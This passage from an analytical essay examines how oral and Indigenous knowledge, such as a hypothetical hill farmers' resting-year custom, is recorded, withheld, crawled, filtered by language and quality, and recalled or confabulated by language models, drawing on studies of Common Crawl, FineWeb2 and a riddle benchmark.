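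Cámara-Leret and Bascompte did not test whether the remedies work, and did not need to. A more serious problem is that "known in only one language" means "recorded in only one language". A use counts as unique because there is no record of it in the other 235 languages (or, for a use that could only be local, in the other languages of its region). Suppose speakers of three languages all share a use, and ethnobotanists had a 0.3 chance of recording it in each. Of the shared uses that were recorded at all, about two-thirds would appear in only one language and look unique. If the chance of recording were 0.9, fewer than 3% would. Without an estimate of how thoroughly researchers interviewed each community, the 75% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of recorded uses that are unique to one language.

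The same incompleteness makes the total loss look smaller than it is. New Guinea alone has around a thousand languages, over four times as many as the study covered. Uses known only to speakers of the omitted languages are not among the 12,495.

### What spoken testimony is worth

When people pass on knowledge by word of mouth, anyone checking a claim has to decide how far to trust them. Sir John Franklin's expedition is the standard example of outsiders trusting spoken testimony too little. Franklin sailed from England in 1845 with HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror* to look for a sea route through the Arctic, and none of the 129 men who entered the ice came back. In 1854 John Rae, a surveyor for the Hudson's Bay Company, returned with Inuit accounts that white men had starved on the march and that some had eaten the dead.

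Charles Dickens attacked these accounts in print. He thought Inuit witnesses untrustworthy and could not believe British sailors would do what the witnesses described. In the terms of the previous section, his prior was so close to zero that hardly any testimony could have changed his mind. In 1997 Anne Keenleyside and colleagues reported cut marks on the crew's bones that fitted the Inuit accounts.

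Inuit had also told nineteenth-century searchers that one of the ships sank off the west coast of the Adelaide Peninsula. Canadian archaeologists found *Erebus* in that area in 2014. Two years later a search crew found *Terror* in a bay of King William Island, after Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk crew member, said he had seen what looked like a mast sticking out of the ice there some years earlier.

This is strong evidence that Dickens was wrong to dismiss the witnesses, but it shows less about oral tradition than people often think. Searchers wrote down much of the testimony within a few decades, some of it from people who had met the crew or visited a ship, and Kogvik was describing something he had seen himself. Neither case tests whether a story survives ten generations of retelling. Franklin's ships are also famous partly because the testimony proved right. To learn how reliable such accounts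 usually are, someone would have to collect many of them before knowing which were correct, then count the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian of central Africa, was a leading figure in developing historians' methods for oral tradition. In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), he separated eyewitness accounts from traditions that have outlived the people who first told them, and treated each tradition as the end of a chain of retellings. The historian asks who told it to whom, on what occasions people perform it, whether its form is fixed (as in a poem that reciters learn by heart) or free, and who gains from the present version, then compares versions and checks them against archaeology, linguistics and written documents. Vansina also observed that communities often have much to tell about recent generations and about their origins, but little about the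 time between. He called this a "floating gap" because it moves forward as the generations pass. Silence about a period in the middle is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened then.

David Henige, a historian who worked on African king lists, was much more sceptical. In *The Chronology of Oral Tradition* (1974), he showed how tellers drop some rulers from a list and stretch it elsewhere to claim a longer history, so dates calculated by multiplying the number of kings by an average reign can be badly wrong. He also documented feedback, in which a story from a printed book enters the oral account and a later researcher records it as independent tradition. Chatbots could well make this worse. If a young farmer reads a model's invented origin story for the resting year and repeats it at a wedding, the next folklorist may collect it in good faith.

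Henige's doubts apply mainly to claims about the distant past, such as when the first hill farmer rested a field. They hardly apply to the irrigation planner's question, which is about something the farmers do now and can describe at first hand. Vansina's advice to trace the chain does apply to it. In the previous section's example, one farmer's word raised the probability that the custom exists from 0.5 to 0.9. A second, equally reliable farmer would raise it to about 0.99 if she spoke from experience of her own fields, but would leave it at 0.9 if she were only repeating what the first farmer told her.

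### The dispute over Indigenous knowledge

In a November 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, Running Horse Collin, a member of the Oglala Lakota, argued that there can be no Indigenous AI within the present framework. She wrote that little Indigenous knowledge exists in a form that models can use, and that translation loses the connections between its concepts. She also objected to the use of Western data as the control for evaluating everything else. Her most fundamental objection was about purpose. As she describes Lakota science, research must serve the preservation of life, so a system that provides information without an ethical aim has already departed from that science.

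In *Is indigenous science really science?*, the evolutionary biologist Coyne (2026) replied that there is one science, and that folk claims become part of it only when they pass its tests. He accepts that Indigenous people have learned a good deal by trial and error, and that willow bark, cinchona and curare led to important drugs. But he points out that the US government spent $2.5 billion over ten years testing herbal and other alternative remedies and found that almost none of them worked.

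Coyne's argument holds for whether a remedy works, since sincere testimony from a thousand patients can't replace a controlled trial. His list of failures is a poor guide to the success rate of Indigenous medicine, though, because it includes shark cartilage and glucosamine, which are better known as modern supplements. He also writes that untested folk knowledge isn't knowledge at all. Taken literally, this would mean that the hill farmers don't know whether they rest their fields, which he surely doesn't intend.

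Running Horse Collin's complaint about the control would fairly apply to a model that requires published studies before it treats a custom as real. Her stronger claim is that information is worthless without an ethically aligned purpose. That doesn't help the irrigation planner, who needs to know about the resting year regardless of what Lakota scholars think of irrigation schemes.

### Knowledge that people withhold

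The missing records described so far are mostly unintended results of schooling, money or habit, but sometimes a community has decided that outsiders should not have its records. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) interviews the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who compares the collection of Māori data to the surveying and taking of Māori land. She fears that companies will take the knowledge abroad and sell it back to the people it came from. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, she and others are considering how to get back data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

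Such claims are called data sovereignty, and they cover much more than secret ceremonies. The GovLab's *Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Governance* (2026) lists culture, language, land and relationships among what communities count as data. Some communities are willing to work with AI companies. UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) describes a questionnaire that a Cherokee Nation taskforce recommended for any AI company hoping to work with the Nation, which has since worked with several. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO and its partners met in New York in September 2026 and backed "data commons", in which a community sets the terms for access to its linguistic and cultural data.

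More recording helps when nobody has written a custom down, but if a community is withholding the custom, a crawler that reaches the material causes the harm the community was trying to prevent.

Withholding also affects how much an empty search result can show. The believer in the previous section brought up secrecy only after the search had failed, which made it a convenient excuse. A community that states publicly what it will not share gives its reason in advance, so anyone estimating coverage can account for it. If the hill farmers talk freely about crops but never about burials, finding nothing on their burial rites is no evidence that they have none. The same applies to academic literature. *Next on Native Bidaské* (Lilya, 2026) reports on new guidelines meant to protect Indigenous knowledge in scholarly publishing. If journals follow them, future papers may well contain fewer details,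 and a literature search will find less even where researchers know more.

A community that keeps the content of a custom private can reduce the harm to itself by disclosing that the custom exists. Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, offers labels that archives can attach to an item, for example to mark it as secret or as suitable only for certain seasons. Such a label would stop a careful reader from denying that the custom exists. Outsiders would also learn from it that there is something to look for, so some communities will reasonably prefer not to disclose even the custom's existence.

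### What recording projects add

A lot of spoken knowledge has already been recorded. PARADISEC, an Australian archive, holds recordings in more than 1,300 languages, many from the Pacific, and lets depositors set conditions on access. In *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI*, Tembine, Bamia and colleagues (2025) object to calling oral languages "low-resource" because some have rich archives of speech and lack only text. The usual software turns speech into text before doing anything else, so it fails on a language that nobody writes. Tembine and colleagues propose models that learn directly from sound. Until such models are widely used, an untranscribed recording adds little to what a chatbot can find.

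Communities can collect speech quickly when they run the project themselves. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, gathered more than 300 hours of labelled recordings in about ten days by asking Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for te reo Māori and kept control of the data. The recordings contain little about Māori customs because the contributors read set phrases.

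*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of recipes from eastern India, comes closer to recording what people do. It contains 1,060 traditional recipes in ten languages, collected from 368 women and 26 men. Contributors used a phone app that gave spoken instructions and worked offline, and they earned $8.68 per recipe. Nearly two-thirds of the recipe steps include audio, so a text-only project would have lost part of what these cooks contributed.

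The team's difficulties may explain why nobody had recorded the dishes before. Some communities distrusted the project until local coordinators explained it. Cooks could not make some dishes out of season because the wild greens grow only in the monsoon or in winter. Local names for ingredients had no standard spelling, and some people wrote in Latin letters instead of the Devanagari script that translation software is designed for.

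Even this project missed the people hardest to reach. The coordinators looked for women aged 15 to 45 who could read and write their language and had access to a smartphone. A grandmother who cannot read could take part only through someone else, even though she may know the most dishes.

Models can also misunderstand dishes that have been recorded. In a small test, Joshi and colleagues asked six models to translate three recipes per language into English. Without background information, the translations were mostly unusable, although many read smoothly. Models turned *jhingi*, a gourd, into prawns and replaced silkworms with mushrooms. Background on the language and a few sample translations helped a lot, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six, still put a chopping board into kitchens that almost never have one. Each such error replaces a true record with a false one that a later search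 could return as fact.

A reader can conclude very little when a dish is missing from the collection. It has 107 recipes in Sadri, a language with about 5.1 million speakers. Suppose that one family in ten cooks the dish, that each contributor knows fifty dishes and picks two or three at random, and that 39 people contribute (roughly the average per language). The chance that the dish appears is about 0.19. If the same 39 people were asked whether they cook it, the chance of at least one "yes" would be about 0.98. If the prior probability that anyone cooks the dish is 0.5, its absence from the collection lowers that probability to about 0.45, while 39 answers of "no" lower it to about 0.02.

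Collections of contributions are therefore good for proving that something exists, but surveys with fixed questions give much better evidence of absence. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) proposes a cheap way to run such surveys by voice. Speakers record a few examples of each word they would use to answer, such as crop names, seasons, "yes" and "no". Software on a phone then matches spoken answers to those words offline and rejects anything it can't match. It cannot output a word that nobody recorded, but it can mistake one recorded word for another. Fendji has published a design but no working system, so nobody yet knows how often it would mistake a "yes" for a "no" in a noisy farmyard. A survey also covers only what its writer thought to ask about. If the form lists crops and fertilisers but has no question about resting the land, the seventh-year custom will be missing from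 its results too.

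## What crawlers and data filters keep

A page about the resting year that reaches the public web still has to get into a training set. Many models get their web pages through Common Crawl, whose public archive goes back to 2008. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that text derived from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. The largest developers also run their own crawlers and rarely describe their filters in detail, so most public evidence comes from Common Crawl and the open datasets researchers build from it.

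### Which pages the crawler fetches

Common Crawl selects pages for each monthly crawl from its records of earlier crawls. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe how it ranks the candidates by harmonic centrality, which is high for a site if many other sites lead to it in a few clicks. Common Crawl also limits the number of pages it takes from each site. Paris and colleagues, who work at Common Crawl, estimate that every crawl visits a stable core of about 40% of the domains in the pool.

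A national newspaper is in that core. But suppose the village school's website has a page on the resting year, and the only link to the site is on a district council's list of schools. The crawler may reach the site one month and miss it the next, or copy only the home page. As Paris and colleagues point out, no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

Common Crawl does capture many small sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the domains in its August 2026 crawl into six tiers by how well linked they were. The bottom two tiers contained 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. These counts exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which have made up 42% of captures since 2019, so a page with only a photograph and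 a one-line caption would not be counted.

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Volunteers have since given it more than 4,700 non-English web addresses to start its crawls from. This could help the village school a great deal if one of the volunteers knows about it.

### How many pages each language gets

Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 35.9% of pages were in English only, 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. The most recent figures for smaller languages come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that quotes Common Crawl's official statistics for the same month. The Albanian figure comes directly from Common Crawl and is for September 2025. The last column assumes a crawl of 2.7 billion pages, about the average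 size.

| Language | Share of pages | Native speakers (approx.) | Pages per 1,000 native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (English-only pages) | 35.9% | 390 million | 2,500 |
| Albanian | 0.0474% | 7 million | 180 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | 65.5 million | 5 |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | 35 million | 4 |
| Kashmiri | under 0.00005% | 7 million | under 0.2 |

The English row is only roughly comparable with the others, because it leaves out very short pages and pages in two languages. Many people also write English as a second language. Neither point comes close to explaining the several-hundred-fold gap between English and Gujarati. Albanian has about a tenth as many speakers as Gujarati but nearly four times its share, a mismatch like the one between Icelandic and Javanese.

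The web may be less English than the crawl. In *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at about 20% of all web pages and Hindi at 3.8%. It puts Hindi at only 0.75% on the million most visited sites. Much of the whole-web total is an estimate rather than a count, but if the pattern is right, a crawler that ranks sites by their links will tend to under-sample Hindi. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that Common Crawl's mix of languages resembles that of the million most visited sites.

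### How detectors label languages

All these shares depend on a program that labels the language of each page, usually by comparing the page's short letter sequences with those typical of each language. Common Crawl's detector, CLD2, can recognise 160 languages, so like the classifiers that Khanna and Li used, it misses or mislabels pages in all the others. It can also mislabel languages on its list. In an example from a forum thread started by García Romero (2023), *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, it labelled a Latin-script text as Bosnian and a Cyrillic one as Serbian, although people write Serbian in both scripts. Some of the missing Kashmiri pages may well be labelled as Urdu, which uses a similar script.

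Newer detectors cover far more languages (around 1,900 for GlotLID). In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on lines from Common Crawl in 109 languages, which more than eighty volunteers had labeled by language. They concluded that the usual tests, which rely on clean text such as professional translations, overstate accuracy on web pages for many languages. None of the eight detectors did well on every kind of text.

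Their own test probably still overestimates how well the detectors work. They used existing detectors to find pages for the volunteers to check, because pages in a language like Shona are too rare to find by reading the web at random. Pages that every detector had missed therefore never entered the test. The team also ran into detection errors while cleaning its data. It used another detector to remove stray English lines, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Nigerian Pidgin because the detector labelled too many genuine lines in those languages as English.

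Pages mislabelled as a rare language can also outnumber the real ones, a problem that better detectors only partly solve. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages in the hill farmers' language and 100 million in a large neighbouring one. If a detector labels 99% of the hill pages correctly and mislabels only one neighbouring page in 50,000 as the hill language, the collection for the hill language will contain 990 real pages and 2,000 wrong ones.

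Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) faced this problem at full scale when they built *FineWeb2*, an open training set drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. For roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the pages seemed to be in another language, and for some small languages related to a large one, the figure can exceed 90%. The team listed words that are common in each language and rare elsewhere. For the affected languages, they discarded pages with none of the listed words unless the web address suggested the page was in that language. In a manual check of three languages, this raised accuracy by up to almost 30%. But the hill farmers' language has no standard spelling, so a genuine page could easily contain none of the spellings on the list.

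Penedo and colleagues also had to choose the minimum confidence score from the language detector for keeping a page. Earlier datasets applied one cut-off to every language. For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 produced the best-performing model and removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. A cut-off of 0.7, which suits some larger languages, would have removed more. Nobody counted how many of the discarded pages were actually in Swahili.

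An audit of the finished collection can't reveal that number either. *GlotCC* (2024), which introduces a similar dataset, reports that in samples from 653 languages, 93% of the text was in the right language on average. This is a good result, but it covers only the pages that were kept. The same pipeline removes pages on which the detector finds several languages, because that is often a sign of noise, although many bilingual people also write that way.

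### What a quality filter removes

Most web text is poor training material, including menus, adverts and lists of product codes, so developers filter it. Some filters are fixed rules. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or lack common English words like "the" and "with". Others are classifiers trained to score how closely a page resembles text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to.

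In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first study of whose pages such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, and extracted each site's topic, country and, for individuals, the owner's social roles. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for whether the page was in English.

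The Gopher rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia, with the other regions in between. Differences by topic and role were much larger:

| Grouping | Lowest removal | Highest removal |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Social role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |

Lucy and colleagues found that heavily filtered pages included product names and specifications from pages that had probably been mostly pictures. Removing these loses little knowledge of customs. The classifiers are more worrying because they partly filtered by topic. Those based on links from Reddit or Wikipedia gave news sites high scores, and the pages of people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Lucy and colleagues also cite earlier work that found GPT-3's quality filter favoured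 high school newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', so a farmer's blog is not at a disadvantage merely for being personal. Researchers had expected organisations to do better than individuals, since organisations can pay editors.

These figures suggest that filters add fairly little to the gap between regions. An Eastern Asian page had a 69% chance of surviving the Gopher rules and a Northern European page had a 74% chance, a relative difference of about 7%. After ten independent filters with the same bias, the Eastern Asian page would be about half as likely to survive as the Northern European one. But before any quality filter runs, English already has several hundred times as many pages per speaker as Gujarati. For most thinly documented communities, getting more pages written and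 crawled would help far more than improving the filter.

This conclusion is limited to pages that had already passed a test for English, so the study can't show what filters do to pages in other languages. The English detectors also disadvantaged some regions more than the Gopher rules did. With CLD2 set to remove about 5% of pages overall, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as those from Northern Europe, partly because many pages mixed English with another language. A page in English that names the resting year in four local spellings could score lower for the same reason.

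Newer filters can also be much stricter than the Gopher rules, which removed about a quarter of pages. FineWeb-Edu, a popular dataset, keeps only English text that a classifier rates as educational. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that less than a tenth of the text in its parent dataset meets that standard. A filter this strict could be far more unfair, but nobody seems to have repeated the *AboutMe* study on it.

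Penedo and colleagues took more care with other languages. They set filtering thresholds for each language using its own Wikipedia, or the text used to train the language detector if it had none, instead of reusing English rules. They tested this method by training models in nine languages, the smallest of which were Swahili and Telugu, and their data beat earlier multilingual datasets in most comparisons. However, a model's average exam score can improve even when a particular custom disappears from its training text.

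One of their last steps affects rare facts directly. After removing duplicates, they repeated some pages up to ten times, depending on how well pages with the same original number of copies had done in the filters. In the French data, pages that had appeared only once did worse than average, so they were included once, while a moderately copied page could be included ten times. This improved the models overall, but a schoolteacher's only account of the resting year would probably be included just once.

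### What is left for a small language

FineWeb2 contains text in 1,868 combinations of language and script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters count separately). Only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 1,320 combinations (about 70%), more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Penedo and colleagues give two reasons for this. Many of these languages have little else online, and the detector was trained on Bible translations for many of them, so it recognises religious text better than everyday writing. Nobody has separated the two effects. If the detector's bias is large, the web contains more everyday writing in small languages than the dataset suggests.

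A Bible translation contains a good deal of the language but very little about its speakers, and it can even mislead. If the text in the hill farmers' language is mostly scripture, a search for a seventh-year rest will find the passage that the Jewish practice comes from. That passage is evidence about ancient Israel, not about the farmers.

Wikipedia articles can also come from very few people. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia. A model trained on them would have learned much of his guesswork as Scots.

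Governments are another large supplier. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the pages in FineWeb-2 (the same dataset) against a list of state media outlets, which ranges from independent public broadcasters to outlets under government control. They found these shares:

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Part of that from controlled outlets |
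|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 6.8% | none |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | none |
| Turkish | 3.4% | mostly controlled |
| Chinese | 0.2% | mostly controlled |

A few newsrooms wrote nearly a fifth of the Uyghur pages, but the table doesn't show how much of that share is Chinese government propaganda. Li and colleagues use a 2025 classification that counts both Chinese government outlets and Radio Free Asia as controlled. Radio Free Asia is funded by the United States and has long reported critically on China's treatment of Uyghurs. The two kinds of outlet would give a model very different accounts of Uyghur religious life.

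For Māori and Scottish Gaelic, a public broadcaster may be one of the best available sources. The danger is greatest when a government restricts a practice and its outlets also produce much of the written record. Those outlets have a reason not to describe the practice as part of ordinary life, so a lack of such descriptions is poor evidence that people have stopped.

### Publishers who block crawlers

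The text available for training also changes from year to year. Since 2023 many publishers have asked AI crawlers to stay away, using a file called robots.txt that lists which programs may copy a site. Compliance is voluntary, but in tests in 2025 the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked Common Crawl and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. Among the top thousand sites, a quarter blocked GPTBot. The rate was higher still among the 3,668 news outlets in the study, at 34.2%. It was 55.4% for outlets that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting and 3.7% for those it scored low.

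The share of text from highly factual outlets in FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, fell from 0.46% in its 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. Li and colleagues found a similar change within state media, where controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise came after 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. They attribute that fall to publishers opting out. State media make up well under 1% of the English crawl, so the change barely affects the crawl as a whole, but it could matter for a country whose English-language news comes mainly from its government.

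Blocking lowers coverage mostly for recent events. Text that crawlers copied before a publisher opted out generally remains in the old snapshots, and datasets such as FineWeb2 go back to 2013. If the hill farmers took up their custom in 2010 and a good newspaper reported it in 2012, a model may still have been trained on the report. A 2025 report in the same newspaper could be missing from the training data, but the model may still find it through a live search, because fewer sites block the programs that fetch pages for a user's question.

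None of this evidence measures small communities directly. The study of blocking covers popular websites, and a village school's site probably doesn't have a robots.txt file that mentions GPTBot. Blocking is more likely to remove coverage in regional and national newspapers, which are often the only outside sources that write about these communities.

### Machine-made pages

Machine translation has been filling the web for longer than chatbots have. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion web sentences that had a translation elsewhere on the web. About 57% belonged to sets in at least three languages, and translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, which suggests that machines had done much of the translating. The 57% is a share of the sentences collected, though people often quote it as a share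 of the whole web. The researchers also concluded that such machine-translated text makes up a large fraction of everything online in smaller languages for which machine translation exists.

Translated pages can make a language look well documented while adding nothing about the people who speak it. A thousand articles on weight loss, translated from English into Amharic, contain nothing about Ethiopian customs. Kenneth Wehr, the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, increasingly by machine translation. In 2025 he successfully asked for it to be closed. The hill farmers' language may avoid this problem for now because no translation program supports it.

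Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 27.5% in the lowest tier of sites by incoming links and 11.6% in the highest. These estimates correct for errors made by the detection programs. However, most pages without English are in large languages such as German and Japanese, so the 17.0% figure isn't a reliable estimate for Amharic or Kashmiri.

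AI-edited text can still have value as a record. If a farmer describes the resting year and a chatbot tidies her grammar, the page is still her testimony. But a crawler has no way to distinguish that page from one a chatbot wrote entirely, after somebody asked it for an article on "ten traditions of the hill country".

### Whether small languages suffer first

Training models on the output of earlier models can cause *model collapse*. The output contains common patterns slightly too often and rare ones not often enough, and the error grows with each generation. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this most threatens communities with little data, because their languages and views are already among the rare patterns. They add that these communities may turn to synthetic text because they can't afford to collect more real text.

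As a simplified example, suppose one text in 10,000 mentions the custom of the resting year, and a model reproduces this proportion exactly. If the next model learns only from 10,000 texts generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the custom, in which case it is lost for good. A custom that appears in one text in a hundred has practically no chance of disappearing this way.

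That case assumes that new text replaces the old. If developers keep the original 10,000 texts and add the new ones, the custom makes up a smaller share of the total but can't vanish. Jarvis and colleagues accept that the most catastrophic results in the literature often come from experiments that replace data unrealistically. They worry about the slower loss of variety, and cite a theoretical model in which an improvement that would otherwise take ten times more data takes a hundred times more if 10% of the dataset is synthetic.

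The argument is a plausible prediction, but *Position* doesn't test it by training successive models on a small language and counting what they lose. Its starting estimate, that machines had generated about 30% of the internet by 2025, also looks too high, since Visokay and colleagues' figures imply about 11% of pages in January of that year. So far, AI-written text is more common in English, where Jarvis and colleagues expect the least harm, than in other languages. A lower share could still harm small languages more, because they have so few human-written pages.

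A direct test would start with a language that has a few thousand human-written pages and a list of the customs they describe. Researchers would train models on successive crawls and count how many of those customs each model could still describe. They would need a detector that can tell human from machine writing in that language. Visokay and colleagues ran only one detector on non-English pages because their other detector caught just 15% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test.

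## What trained models recall of thinly documented people and customs

A page about the resting year can be crawled and pass every filter, yet the trained model may still recall nothing from it when asked an ordinary question. The worked example for the hill farmers assumed that a model had an even chance of recalling a record in its training text, which is probably too high for a custom with only one page.

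### Why rare facts fade

In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether rare facts were simply harder, the researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, and its accuracy fell on the questions those documents had supported. The same year, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues measured subjects' popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular subjects.

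Part of the reason is that a fact's total effect on the model's weights is roughly proportional to how often it appears. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, explain that later adjustments to the weights can overwrite the few that a rare fact produces. Learning a rare fact also does little to reduce the model's training error. Suppose the training text has one page on the seventh-year rest and thousands on fields that farmers rest every second or third year. A model that always predicts the shorter cycles will be wrong on one page, which adds almost nothing to its total error.

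A model also represents more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so concepts overlap, and common ones tend to obscure rare ones. Even a stored fact may be recalled only when the prompt closely resembles the text it came from. A user who quotes the schoolteacher's spelling of the term for the resting year might get an answer that a user asking in English about "fallow periods" would not. Badhe and colleagues review other people's findings and don't estimate how much each mechanism contributes.

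### How far larger models help

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic papers on each of 24 topics. They scored whether the papers existed, had the right details and were relevant. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), S is the number of published papers on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a topic with 1.2 million papers, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 32 papers, it gives 0.04 for the smaller model and 0.35 for the larger. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

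Larger models do reach further into obscure material. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion version. But the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the topic with 32 papers, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues extrapolate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.)

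That contrast overstates how badly the best model generally did on obscure topics. Across all 24 topics, the number of papers barely predicted DeepSeek V4 Pro's score (rank correlation 0.02). The rural topic is also harder for a reason unrelated to memory. It has only 32 papers, so a model asked for ten must name nearly a third of the literature, whereas on a topic with 1.2 million papers it can name the ten most famous. Greater model size seems to have removed much of the penalty for moderately obscure topics, at least in English-language scholarship. Models may recall village customs less well, because academic references are probably over-represented in training text.

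### Riddles from 62 communities

Riddles come closer to the knowledge people pass on by word of mouth. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 167 volunteers wrote 6,191 new riddles in their own languages, and another native speaker checked each one. The riddles come from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, across 51 languages and 45 countries. They are not recordings of oral tradition, although some borrow its forms.

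A riddle tests recall and reasoning together. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the solver has to read this as 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history, and remember that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. Some models answered with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others gave the date without the name.

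The team tested 28 model configurations. Native speakers scored more than half of the 170,520 answers, automatic rules dealt with the simplest cases, and a pair of AI judges scored most of the rest when they agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, at 79.4%. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell with the number of pages Common Crawl holds in the language:

| Pages in Common Crawl | Accuracy |
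|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 37.0% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 30.8% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 18.0% |
| Under 10,000, or none detected | 12.7% |

Scores still varied a lot between communities within each level, with a standard deviation of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eight hardest communities included Swahili speakers in Kenya, despite their place in the second level, and Sudanese Arabic speakers, whom the table places at the top because all varieties of Arabic share one page count. Sudan's community is thinly documented even though it speaks a well-documented language. No model scored above 22% on riddles in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia.

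Some of this variation probably comes from the writers. Models averaged 46.3% accuracy on Chinese-language riddles from Singapore and 28.5% on those from China, yet the web is very unlikely to have less about China. Most communities had only one or two writers, and nearly half of the writers who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty. A low score for one community may therefore mean that its writer was good at writing hard riddles. The fall in accuracy across the four levels is stronger evidence, because each level averages over several communities.

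The language of the question explains only part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The models scored about 69% on communities with high-resource languages, so translation closed about a fifth of the gap. Accuracy on the Sudanese Arabic riddles did not detectably improve. Translation can destroy a clue, so these figures may understate how much language matters. Still, the models probably also lacked much of the content.

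Models sometimes recall the broader tradition around a custom but not the custom itself. A riddle in Konkani, a language of India's west coast, describes a layered sweet that people make at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, a Goan pudding, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it.

Newer models may do considerably better. When the team turned most of the riddles into crosswords, GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3% of the answers correctly, although a crossword reveals each answer's length and some of its letters. The benchmark can't show whether rural knowledge is improving at the same rate, because it scores each community as a whole. It would count a hill farmer and a radio presenter in the capital as members of the same community if they spoke the same language.

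### Inventing and denying

A model that recalls nothing about the seventh-year rest can wrongly say that the farmers have no such custom, which would lead the planner to budget for seven harvests. It can also invent details, such as a harvest goddess whom the resting year supposedly honours. The planner might then allow for the resting year but put up a sign honouring a goddess unknown there.

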